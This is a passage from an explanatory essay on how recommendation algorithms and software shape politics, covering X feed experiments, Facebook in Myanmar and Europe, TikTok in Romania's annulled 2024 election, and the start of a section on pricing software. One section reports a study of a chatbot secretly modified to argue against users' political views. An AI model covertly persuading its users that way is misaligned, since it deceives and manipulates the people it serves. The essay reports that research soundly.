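Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, published in *Science* in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted X's algorithmic feed as the page loaded and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of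 the eight counted as hostile, and the extension changed their position in the feed.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the summer of the 2024 election campaign. The extension left their feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Each person then rated the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

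People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other side than the control group, and people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The researchers compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison makes the effects look large mostly because the national average moves slowly, at around 0.7 degrees a year. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while reading, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

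Unlike switching off the algorithm, moving hostile posts down the feed affected people who had used the algorithm for a long time. This makes sense if the accounts people follow are part of the reason switching it off does so little. A chronological feed still includes every post from the angry accounts a person follows, whereas the extension moved hostile posts down whoever had written them. A feed's influence may therefore be easier to reverse by changing what it ranks highly than by removing the ranking. But the extension experiment measured feelings towards opponents, while the experiment on X's own algorithm changed opinions about current issues and not those feelings. The extension experiment also ended with a survey the next day, so nobody knows whether the warmer feelings lasted.

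About 74% of participants saw no effect of the extension on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The extension also didn't significantly change how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted things. A platform's owner could therefore probably reduce hostility without losing many users, or increase it without many users noticing.

Neither experiment shows that X's owner, Elon Musk, has used the algorithm this way. Musk bought the platform in 2022 and endorsed Trump in July 2024, about a year after the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. But Huszár and colleagues had already found that the feed algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, under different owners, favoured right-wing content. Ranking posts by engagement can produce a tilt that nobody chose. The measured shifts in opinion show that the feed's effects spill over into politics.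 They would support a claim about control only if there were also evidence that the owner used the ranking to get decisions made outside the platform.

Without access to such evidence, outsiders have to rely on experiments, which usually need the platform's help. In CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), which discusses the re-ranking experiment, Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen note that platforms rarely give this help. Gauthier's team and Piccardi's both worked without it, but their samples were much smaller than Meta could provide.

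### Compared with a chatbot that argues in secret

A chatbot could also influence what people think without their knowing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot modified to argue against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

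The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. Converting these effects to standard deviations allows a comparison with the result from X. If opinions follow a bell curve, it also allows an estimate of how far each effect would move someone who starts in the middle of 100 people ranked by opinion.

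| | Shift in standard deviations | New position among 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot | 0.034 | 51st |
| Seven weeks of X's algorithm, for people who had used the chronological feed | 0.12 | 55th |
| One openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot | 0.36 | 64th |

X's algorithm seems to have had three to four times the effect of the secretly persuasive chatbot, but the confidence interval for X runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the two effects could be nearly the same size. The outcomes also differ, since the result for X combines many opinions, some about events in the news that summer, while the chatbot had to change an existing view on one policy.

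The amount of exposure is a likely reason for any real difference. Users could see the chatbot's arguments only when a conversation touched on the policy, and most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy. About half the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political. At 100 posts a day, a user would see roughly 2,500 political posts in seven weeks, although most would have appeared in some form on the chronological feed too.

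Chatbots have a limited effect in secret even though they can be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because they could bring up more information faster. But people have to agree to such a conversation, and Velez and colleagues argue that experiments which assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy. Feeds are less limited in this way because their users come back every day for other reasons and see political posts along the way.

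Human editors can have similar effects. In 2007, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns where they hadn't. They estimated that the channel had increased the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Unlike a TV channel, software can give each user a different selection of news, which makes any tilt harder for outsiders to see.

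### What a comparison between users leaves out

The 7.4-point shift describes people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of a sample limited to regular X users, so it can't be generalized to all X users or to the American electorate. The other three quarters were already using the algorithm, and nobody recorded their opinions from before they first saw it. Many voters don't use X at all. The experiment also measured opinions rather than votes, and votes depend heavily on party loyalties, which didn't change.

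Comparisons between users can also miss effects that reach everyone. Suppose politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm shows those posts to more people. People with a chronological feed read them too, and people who have never opened X hear about them on television. Say this makes everyone 5 points colder towards the other party, and using the algorithmic feed adds 1 more. An experiment comparing the two feeds would measure only the 1-point difference. That is the correct effect of changing one person's feed, but it leaves out the 5 points that the algorithm added for everyone.

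*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a similar criticism of this line of research. Randomized experiments tend to find small or conflicting effects of social media, and reviews of the evidence often conclude that the public therefore worries too much. The paper argues that such experiments depend on assumptions that social media can easily violate, especially when the question concerns a whole society. It recommends combining them with observational data, as is done in climate science and epidemiology, where researchers also have no second Earth or second population to experiment on.

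The criticism is sound, but it doesn't show that the effects that experiments miss are large or harmful. Some could offset those that experiments measure. If X's algorithm makes conservative activists more prominent, for instance, their opponents may campaign harder or move to other platforms. Observational studies can detect such society-wide changes, but can't easily separate the algorithm's effects from those of other events in the same years, including a pandemic and several bitter elections.

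The longest of these feed experiments lasted three months, so it is unclear whether small changes would add up over the years or fade as people get used to the feed. The results from X offer one hint. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers very close to those of people who had been using it all along. For example, 40.9% of those who had switched it on and 41.0% of the long-term users didn't have a positive view of Zelensky. If the algorithm kept pushing opinions in the same direction at the same rate, its long-term users would probably be much further to the right. Its effect may instead come mostly early on and then level off, but the two groups differed from the start, so their similar answers could also be a coincidence.

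## Facebook's ranking, violence in Myanmar and party messages in Europe

Experiments that compare users with different feeds can miss changes that affect everyone, including people who never open the app. Investigators and journalists have looked for such effects of Facebook in Myanmar and Europe. In Myanmar, they asked whether the platform had helped cause the mass killing of the Rohingya in 2017. In Europe, political parties complained that a new ranking formula had changed what they published. In both cases Facebook was ranking posts for engagement, as usual, and there is no sign that anyone at the company wanted either result.

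### Myanmar in 2017

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine state, in western Myanmar. In August 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya insurgent group, the army began a campaign there. Soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned villages, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was the court's first such ruling against a state. The court said that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026).

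Facebook reached Myanmar in 2011. By 2018 about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). But hatred of the Rohingya is much older. The court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts, according to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026). In 2012, when only about 1% of the population was online, violence in Rakhine drove some 140,000 people from their homes.

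Facebook could have worsened the violence in Myanmar just by giving everyone, including the army, an easy way to reach millions of people. Its ranking could also have shown hateful posts to people who would not otherwise have seen them. Only the ranking's effect would count as an algorithm's influence, and investigators differed in how closely they examined it.

### What the investigators could see

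A United Nations fact-finding mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and collected hateful posts. In March 2018 its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission was more cautious in its report that August. It called the role of social media significant and Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate, but recommended an independent examination of how far posts had led to real violence. The mission regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. Without those figures, it is hard to judge the ranking. On the day the report came out, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018), and removed the army commander's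 page along with dozens of others.

Facebook also paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess the platform's effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR kept editorial control and spoke to about 60 people there for the study, which it carried out between May and September 2018, according to its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR attributed the harm to a minority of users who wanted to incite violence, in a country where most people were still learning to judge what they read online. Facebook agreed that it hadn't done enough to prevent this. News outlets treated that as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) found the assessment itself much milder. If misuse by a few people fully explains the harm, Facebook's ranking hardly matters, and the company mainly needed more moderators who could read Burmese.

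Amnesty International rejected that explanation in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), which argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had "substantially contributed" to the harm they suffered. The report drew on interviews with refugees and on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had leaked in 2021. In one document from 2019, staff wrote that recommendations and the pursuit of engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on Facebook. Another, from 2020, concerned a video by Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who were watching something else.

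The figure for Wirathu's video is the most direct evidence that recommendations affected what people in Myanmar watched, since most of the video's viewers hadn't looked for it. But the figure covers only one video, three years after the killings. The rest of the leaked research is mostly about Facebook in general, so it suggests that an effect in Myanmar is likely but doesn't measure it.

The army also ran its own operation on the platform. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that gathers evidence for prosecutions, examined posts from July to December 2017 on 43 pages that Facebook later removed. Its report, *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), found that the army had secretly run pages that looked unconnected to it, including some about celebrities and entertainment, and had used them to spread hate speech. The army wrote these posts and built the audience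 for them. Many users followed the pages, so even a chronological feed would have shown them the posts, though Facebook's ranking may have spread them further.

There is therefore strong evidence that hatred spread widely on Facebook and that the army used the platform deliberately. The ranking probably made this worse. How many people died as a result is unknown, and the number could be small, because an army can order soldiers to burn a village without the public's approval. Propaganda can still matter by persuading civilians to join in or making others less willing to object.

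Unlike most of the price falls in the 2010 flash crash, these deaths cannot be reversed, whatever Facebook's share in them was. The court ordered Myanmar to pay compensation and let the refugees return, but it cannot enforce the order, and about 1.2 million Rohingya still live in Bangladesh.

Rohingya refugees have faced hostility in other countries too. In October 2026 attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia. Two clips that seemed to show young Rohingya challenging Malays to a fight had gone viral on Facebook, and police believe they triggered the attack, according to New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026). One of the men shown says someone misused his photo to make the clips.

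### When Facebook goes down in Germany

The army's campaign in Myanmar is a single case with nothing to compare it with, so Germany offers a better test of whether Facebook can turn hostility into violence. Müller and Schwarz (2017), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 attacks on refugees there over two years. They measured how much hostility was circulating each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. In weeks with many such posts, attacks increased more in towns where more people used social media.

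That pattern doesn't prove much by itself. Suppose that in a week with many hostile posts there are three attacks per hundred towns where few people use Facebook, and five per hundred where many do. Facebook might have caused the extra two, or people in the towns with more Facebook users might react more strongly to the same television news.

A Facebook outage can help distinguish between these explanations. During the outage, attacks should stay at five per hundred if residents are reacting to television, but drop to about three if they are reacting to Facebook. Outages usually have technical causes unrelated to how a town's residents feel about refugees, so they come close to a random experiment.

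Müller and Schwarz used two kinds of outage. A local internet outage affects one area while similar towns stay online, but it also cuts people off from news sites and messaging apps. A Facebook outage leaves those sites and apps working, but it affects the whole country at once. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that outages eliminated the link between social media and attacks. The link was also weaker when other big news distracted people, and posts about subjects other than refugees didn't predict attacks.

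This is good evidence that Facebook helped to spread the violence, but major outages are rare and short, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The New York Times' *Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests* made the study famous by reporting about 50% more attacks in towns with unusually heavy Facebook use. Some of this difference between towns may have other causes.

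An outage also shuts off the whole platform, including private groups and the means to arrange a meeting, so the German study can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of everything else. Media without any ranking have had similar effects. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive the radio station RTLM during the 1994 genocide with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts caused about 10% of the participation in the violence.

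### The Rohingya lawsuit

In 2021 a Rohingya refugee sued Meta in California, and another later joined her. They sought at least $150 billion for a class of victims. They mainly argued that Facebook's ranking changed what people wrote as well as what they read. Judge Ryan Nelson illustrated this argument in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In his example, a user posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya plot. The story gets angry comments and shares, so the software shows it to more people, who also respond. The user sees this attention, which the plaintiffs called "social rewards", and writes more stories like it.

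On 28 April 2026 the court upheld the dismissal of the case. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post, and the court had held in earlier decisions that recommending a post counts as publishing it. The judges also noted that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the software treated posts against the Rohingya differently from other posts. Judges assume at this stage of a case that the alleged facts are true, so the court did not decide whether Facebook contributed to the genocide.

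All three judges thought their court had stretched the law too far, and two of them urged a larger panel to reconsider it. The plaintiffs asked for that rehearing and Meta opposed it, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The decision still stood on 3 November 2026, when another Ninth Circuit panel cited it in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) and rejected a claim about Instagram's recommendations.

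That panel did allow a claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report sex trafficking. The Rohingya plaintiffs had similarly complained that people could post on Facebook in Burmese but report posts only in English. They lost the chance to argue this because their lawyers barely mentioned it on appeal.

### Thirty points for a comment

The idea of social rewards applies to anyone who writes for an audience, including political parties. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and relatives. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said this would be better for people's wellbeing. The documents Haugen leaked, which the Wall Street Journal began publishing in September 2021, show that staff were also worried that users had been commenting and posting less.

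The documents describe a points system. In an early version, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction (such as an angry face) or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Facebook adjusted the points based on how closely the people involved were connected.

The software has to rank a post before the user has seen it, so it relies on predictions. Leaving out the adjustments, a post's score for one user is the chance of each response multiplied by its points. Suppose a party can publish either a post about new bus lanes or an attack on its rival, and each user responds in one way at most:

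| | Chance of a like (1 point) | Chance of an angry reaction (5 points) | Chance of a significant comment (30 points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post about bus lanes | 10% | 0% | 1% | 0.40 |
| Attack on the rival | 4% | 3% | 4% | 1.39 |

Eleven per cent of users respond to each post, but the post containing the attack scores about three and a half times as much. A comment gets the same points whether it thanks the author or insults them. Facebook introduced this formula too late to affect the killings in Myanmar, which happened under an earlier version of engagement ranking.

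### Parties and publishers adapt

In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that political parties in several European countries had complained that their policy posts now got much less engagement, which left them more dependent on attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had also learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but eventually used them because they worked.

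If the Polish estimate is right, the party's negative posts rose from one to four for every positive post. But the estimate comes from a single team, which had a reason to blame Facebook for its own choices. Poland also held local elections in late 2018 and was preparing for two national campaigns in 2019, and parties usually attack each other more when an election is near. The complaints are more convincing together, because parties in countries with different election dates described the same change.

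In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook about an article titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received some 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti complained that Facebook's new ranking formula rewarded this kind of article, and that his staff felt they had to make bad content or see their work do poorly.

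Meta replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but the parties had complained only that the change had made their own messages more negative. Zuckerberg later said it would make no sense for the company to push angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear next to it. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Facebook promoted anger on purpose, but it doesn't address a ranking formula that unintentionally gives angry posts more reach.

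### Do politicians learn from likes?

Independent research supports parts of the parties' account. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million posts on Facebook and Twitter by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the other political side raised the odds that people would share the post by about 67%. Politicians who attack their opponents therefore get more shares on average.

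Jeremy Frimer and colleagues (2023) used software to rate the incivility of all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress posted over about a decade from 2009. Incivility rose by 23%. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and when a politician's uncivil tweets got more of them, that politician posted more uncivil tweets afterwards. Politicians may have been learning from the response, or they may have become angrier at the same time as their supporters.

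Experiments can rule that out, at least for ordinary people. William Brady and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern among 7,331 Twitter users, then had volunteers use a simulated social network where the researchers controlled the likes. When outraged posts got more likes, the volunteers learned to choose them more often.

None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking. Twitter's feed was chronological until 2016, which covers most of the period that Frimer and colleagues studied, and politicians could see their likes throughout. An audience that enjoys attacks will reward them in any feed. Ranking makes the reward bigger, because each angry comment also brings the post new readers. To test the effect of Facebook's change directly, researchers could compare what European parties posted on Facebook with what the same parties posted on Twitter, before and after January 2018. If the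 formula caused the shift, negative posts should have increased mainly on Facebook.

### Voters who never open the app

If a party only makes its Facebook posts nastier, it mainly affects people on Facebook. The effect goes further if the party also changes its speeches, television appearances or policies. Haugen said parties had told Facebook's researchers that they were taking positions they thought were bad for society because those positions did well on the platform. Even voters without internet access would then be choosing between parties that had adapted to Facebook's points system.

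The evidence for this last step is much weaker than for the change in tone. It consists mainly of what parties told Facebook's researchers, and nobody seems to have traced a particular policy to the ranking. Parties have also adapted to other media. American campaigns ran attack advertisements on television in the 1960s. But a party on Facebook can see the response to a post within hours and adjust the next one, while a television campaign has to wait for polls to learn whether an attack worked.

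By choosing a few numbers for its ranking, Facebook changed the incentives of parties in many countries at once, though it gained no control over any party's programme. Only the company could undo the change, and it did so in part. In spring 2020 it reduced the boost for posts on politics and health that its software predicted people would reshare widely. Staff proposed doing the same for other subjects, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The Washington Post reported from internal documents that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

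In 2021 Facebook began showing users less political content altogether. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that it would bring political content back.

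## TikTok and Romania's annulled election of 2024

European parties complained to Facebook about its ranking, and in Romania a court acted on a similar suspicion about TikTok. On 6 December 2024, two days before the final round of a presidential election, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole vote. One of its reasons, given in *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), was that a candidate's campaign had abused the algorithms of social media platforms.

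### From a surprise winner to a rerun

The candidate was Călin Georgescu, an anti-Western nationalist who ran without a party. He polled below 1% at the start of November and at 10.6% on 20–21 November, according to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). On 24 November he came first with 22.94%, or more than two million votes. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European reformist, finished second. Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu finished third and missed the second round by fewer than 3,000 votes.

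The Constitutional Court ordered a recount after a losing candidate complained, and on 2 December it confirmed the first-round result, according to *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*, a decision of the European Court of Human Rights. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes by the interior ministry and the intelligence services. The Constitutional Court then took up the matter again on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the election, including votes already cast in the second round.

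Georgescu tried to stand again, but the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his candidacy on 9 March 2025 (Andreescu, 2025). In the first round of the rerun, on 4 May, the nationalist George Simion won 40.96% and Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won 20.99%. Dan won the second round two weeks later with about 54%.

The charge that TikTok distorted the 2024 election combines three claims: that a coordinated campaign took place, that TikTok's recommender system amplified it, and that this changed the result. The evidence for coordination is strong, but there is less evidence for amplification and very little on how this affected votes.

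### Volunteers, fake accounts and paid influencers

A Telegram channel called Propagator told its subscribers which videos to post and which hashtags and emojis to add. It also explained how to re-record and alter a video so that TikTok would treat it as original. This was clearly coordination, but estimates of its size differ enormously.

| Accounts | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | The network tied directly to Georgescu's campaign, according to the intelligence service |
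| 1,183 | Accounts that used the tag #CG11 in all their videos, according to TikTok |
| 83 | Accounts that commented with a set string of emojis and his name, according to TikTok |
| 76 | Accounts created and used only to promote him, according to TikTok |

TikTok attributed most of the 1,183 accounts to real people who supported Georgescu by choice. Nearly a quarter of the comments from the group of 83 came from his official account. The Telegram channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and grew to 5,005 in the week after he won.

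The intelligence service noted that the 25,000 accounts shared no technical resources and each had its own internet address. It took this as a sign of deliberate design, but 25,000 ordinary supporters with their own phones would look the same. The behaviour of 797 older accounts is more suspicious, because they did almost nothing until 11 November, when the whole network became active.

The service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reports TikTok's view that the people involved were "basically coordinated volunteers". It mentions a skilled marketing company behind them, but no bot farms on the platform. TikTok later reported a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and AUR, Simion's party. However, Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024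 elections* (2026) dates that activity to December, after the first round.

Some people who promoted Georgescu were also paid, although he declared a campaign budget of zero. TikTok confirmed to the authorities that Bogdan Peșchir, a programmer who had worked for cryptocurrency firms, gave $381,000 in the month before the vote to users who promoted Georgescu. A South African company, FA Agency, offered influencers €1,000 to share a single video. Prosecutors have since charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000, according to VSquare.

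A rival party may have paid for another part of Georgescu's online promotion. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* describes a campaign in November 2024 that used more than 100 influencers, who together had about 8 million active followers. Some of their videos looked neutral but carried tags that the intelligence service linked to Georgescu. In December, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payments for one such campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate and no obvious reason to help Georgescu. His supporters may have taken over the campaign's tag.

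Russia's role is even less clear. According to Spotmedia's *Analysis of declassified reports*, only one of the five declassified notes points to a significant Russian role. That note, the Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024), bases this on Russia's record in other countries. The domestic intelligence service wrote that a state actor had "allegedly" coordinated the accounts. It also counted over 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. It considered the methods typical of a state, but had no clear data on who the attacker was or whether the attacks affected the election.

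### What TikTok's software added

TikTok's For You feed mostly shows videos from accounts the user doesn't follow, so ranking has more influence on what people see there than it would in a feed of friends' posts. This ranking can also let a small, organised group reach many people. Suppose the software shows each new video to 1,000 users, then shows it to more if at least 80 respond. A video with 60 responses would go no further. But comments from 25 members of a Telegram channel would bring the total to 85, and the video might then reach 100,000 users, hardly any of whom have heard of the channel. TikTok's real rules are more complicated, but the example shows why the number of coordinated accounts is a poor guide to their reach.

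The intelligence service described another possible advantage for Georgescu. Many of his videos lacked the markings that Romanian law requires on election material, and TikTok classed posts from the network as entertainment. These posts therefore circulated freely, while TikTok heavily filtered those of other candidates. If this is right, the software favoured Georgescu because it did not identify his posts as election material, which could have happened without anyone at TikTok wanting him to win.

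TikTok denies that it was careless. It said that it doesn't accept paid political advertisements and that it acted within 24 hours on the videos the authorities reported, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). But the intelligence service recorded almost 30 hours between the request on 21 November and TikTok's confirmation, and wrote that Romanians could still see some of the material on election day. TikTok also said that it had removed 66,000 fake accounts and 10 million fake followers before the first round, according to the Institute for the Study of War, but these totals aren't specific to Georgescu.

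*TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) reports that the campaign group Global Witness used test accounts to check the For You feed and found that it favoured Georgescu over Lasconi. A new account has no history, so its user's past choices can't explain this result. The supply of videos might explain it, because a surprise winner attracts more videos and more viewers than the runner-up. Albert leaves the cause open. The test also seems to have taken place after the first round, so it can't show what people saw in the two weeks before that vote, when amplification would have mattered most.

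TikTok's records could settle much of this, because they would show how many views came from recommendations and whether those views followed bursts of coordinated comments.

### How many votes it would have taken

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu. For the campaign to have put him in the second round, it must have won him at least that many votes, about one in six of his total, from people who would otherwise have stayed at home or chosen a minor candidate. If those voters would otherwise have split evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, about 235,000 votes, or one in nine, would have been enough.

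A shift of that size is possible. The influencers in the interior ministry's note had about 8 million followers in total, so even the higher figure is less than 5% of that number, though many followers will have been counted more than once or been too young to vote. Voters also knew little about Georgescu, and it is easier to create a first impression than to change someone's party loyalty. But the experiments on X, which found shifts of a few points on particular issues, did not measure votes or study TikTok.

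The intelligence service wrote that the campaign had "managed to ensure his victory". Its evidence is mainly that Georgescu's poll numbers rose in the same two weeks that the accounts became active. Support can also rise late for ordinary reasons. Prices had been rising quickly, and many voters were tired of the two big parties, which governed together. In October the Constitutional Court had barred another nationalist, Diana Șoșoacă, whose supporters needed a new candidate. The polls may also have missed some of his voters, particularly those abroad.

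The rerun suggests that much of the support for a nationalist president didn't depend on the 2024 campaign. Georgescu and Simion together won about 37% in November 2024. Simion alone won 41% in May 2025, after TikTok had taken extra precautions. The comparison is imperfect because Georgescu was famous by then and the annulment had angered many of his supporters.

### The court's defenders and critics

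The court held that voters had been misinformed, that Georgescu had received preferential treatment on social media, and that his declared budget of zero contradicted the intelligence notes. It also reasoned that his exposure had reduced that of the other candidates in direct proportion. This makes some sense for a feed, since a user who watches one video isn't watching another, but the ruling contains no viewing figures and no estimate of how many votes the campaign had changed.

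The ruling's defenders can reply that the court didn't need to work out how many votes the campaign changed, because hidden spending and unmarked advertising break electoral law however many people they persuade. A runner who takes drugs loses the medal even if he would have won without them. The court also had only two days. If it had waited, it might have had to remove a sitting president, which would have been far harder than repeating a vote. Ciolacu called the annulment "the only correct solution", according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart*. The National Liberals also considered it necessary, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2024). But Ciolacu's party and the National Liberals had both just lost, so their approval is weak evidence that the ruling was right.

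Georgescu and two nationalist parties called the annulment a judicial coup. People who had no sympathy for him criticized it too. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" and pointed out that the same court had ruled the other way four days earlier. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) argued that the notes don't even suggest foreign funding, and that every campaign has a group chat for coordination. The comparison with the runner also has a weakness, because the court did more than disqualify one candidate. It also discarded the votes of the 77% who had chosen someone else and cancelled a second round that Lasconi might have won.

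The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reported in January 2025 that a court may annul an election only under certain conditions. It warned against relying on classified intelligence alone. Lasconi took this as confirmation that the ruling was abusive, but the commission had said it had no power to review the ruling or the facts of the case, according to Secunda TV. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint because the right to free elections in the European Convention doesn't cover presidential elections like Romania's, so the court didn't examine the evidence either.

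The critics have the better argument about evidence. The notes justified investigating the money and the unmarked videos, but they don't support the court's confident statements about distorted votes.

### A large effect even if no votes moved

The court annulled the election two days before it was due to end. The ruling extended the outgoing president's term, as *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) describes, and the country waited until May 2025 to choose a successor. The feed affected the state through what the judges believed about it, so these effects would have been just as large if the judges were wrong and the coordinated accounts had changed nobody's vote.

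What happened on TikTok affected the election, but TikTok's owners and software gained no control over who governs Romania. The court and the electoral bureau made those decisions, and in doing so used more power over the election than they usually do.

Losing candidates and their supporters can now use the same reasoning. *Cerere de anulare a alegerilor* (2025), a petition against the rerun, repeated the 2024 ruling's wording about "multiple irregularities" that together undermined the principles of democratic elections, but the court confirmed Dan's victory. A foreign government could also conclude that it can disrupt an election without winning votes, if it leaves signs that it tried to influence them.

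### Where the cases stand in late 2026

The European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) announced the case on 17 December 2024. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their services, including risks to elections. The Commission is examining whether TikTok did enough to stop people from manipulating its recommender system and whether it handled paid political content properly. It had already ordered TikTok to preserve the relevant data. TikTok could have broken these rules without affecting the result, so a finding against it would not show that the campaign decided the vote.

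The law sets no deadline for the Commission's investigation. In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting facts, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its response "unacceptably slow". On 8 October a spokesman said the Commission was asking TikTok for a considerable amount of evidence and also learning from other European elections, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026). TikTok risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. It has taken steps to detect and label political accounts better.

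Georgescu is a defendant in three criminal cases, but none is mainly about TikTok. In August 2026 Romania's High Court allowed his trial for actions against the constitutional order to go ahead (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). That case concerns alleged plans for violence after the annulment, and his co-defendants are the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others. He is also on trial for promoting Romania's interwar fascist movement (Ciobanu, 2026, *Călin Georgescu, în boxa acuzaților în procesul de propagandă legionară*). On 12 November prosecutors indicted him for fraud over a €1.1 million loan guarantee (Veridica, *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*). The bribery charges against Peșchir are much more closely related to what happened on TikTok.

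The Commission has moved further on a different complaint about the same feed. On 6 November 2026 it made a preliminary finding that For You breaks the Digital Services Act by drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. TikTok can still contest the finding, which concerns mental health, not elections.

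## Pricing software at German petrol stations and at Amazon

It is hard to know how many Romanians TikTok's feed persuaded, because the viewing records are private. Prices are easier to study, since sellers have to show them to customers. Economists have found several ways pricing algorithms could raise prices without any agreement between sellers, and the simplest doesn't require the software to learn anything.

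Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them €30. Both charge €40, and one considers cutting its price to €38:

| | Kettles it sells in a week | Its profit |
|---|---|---|
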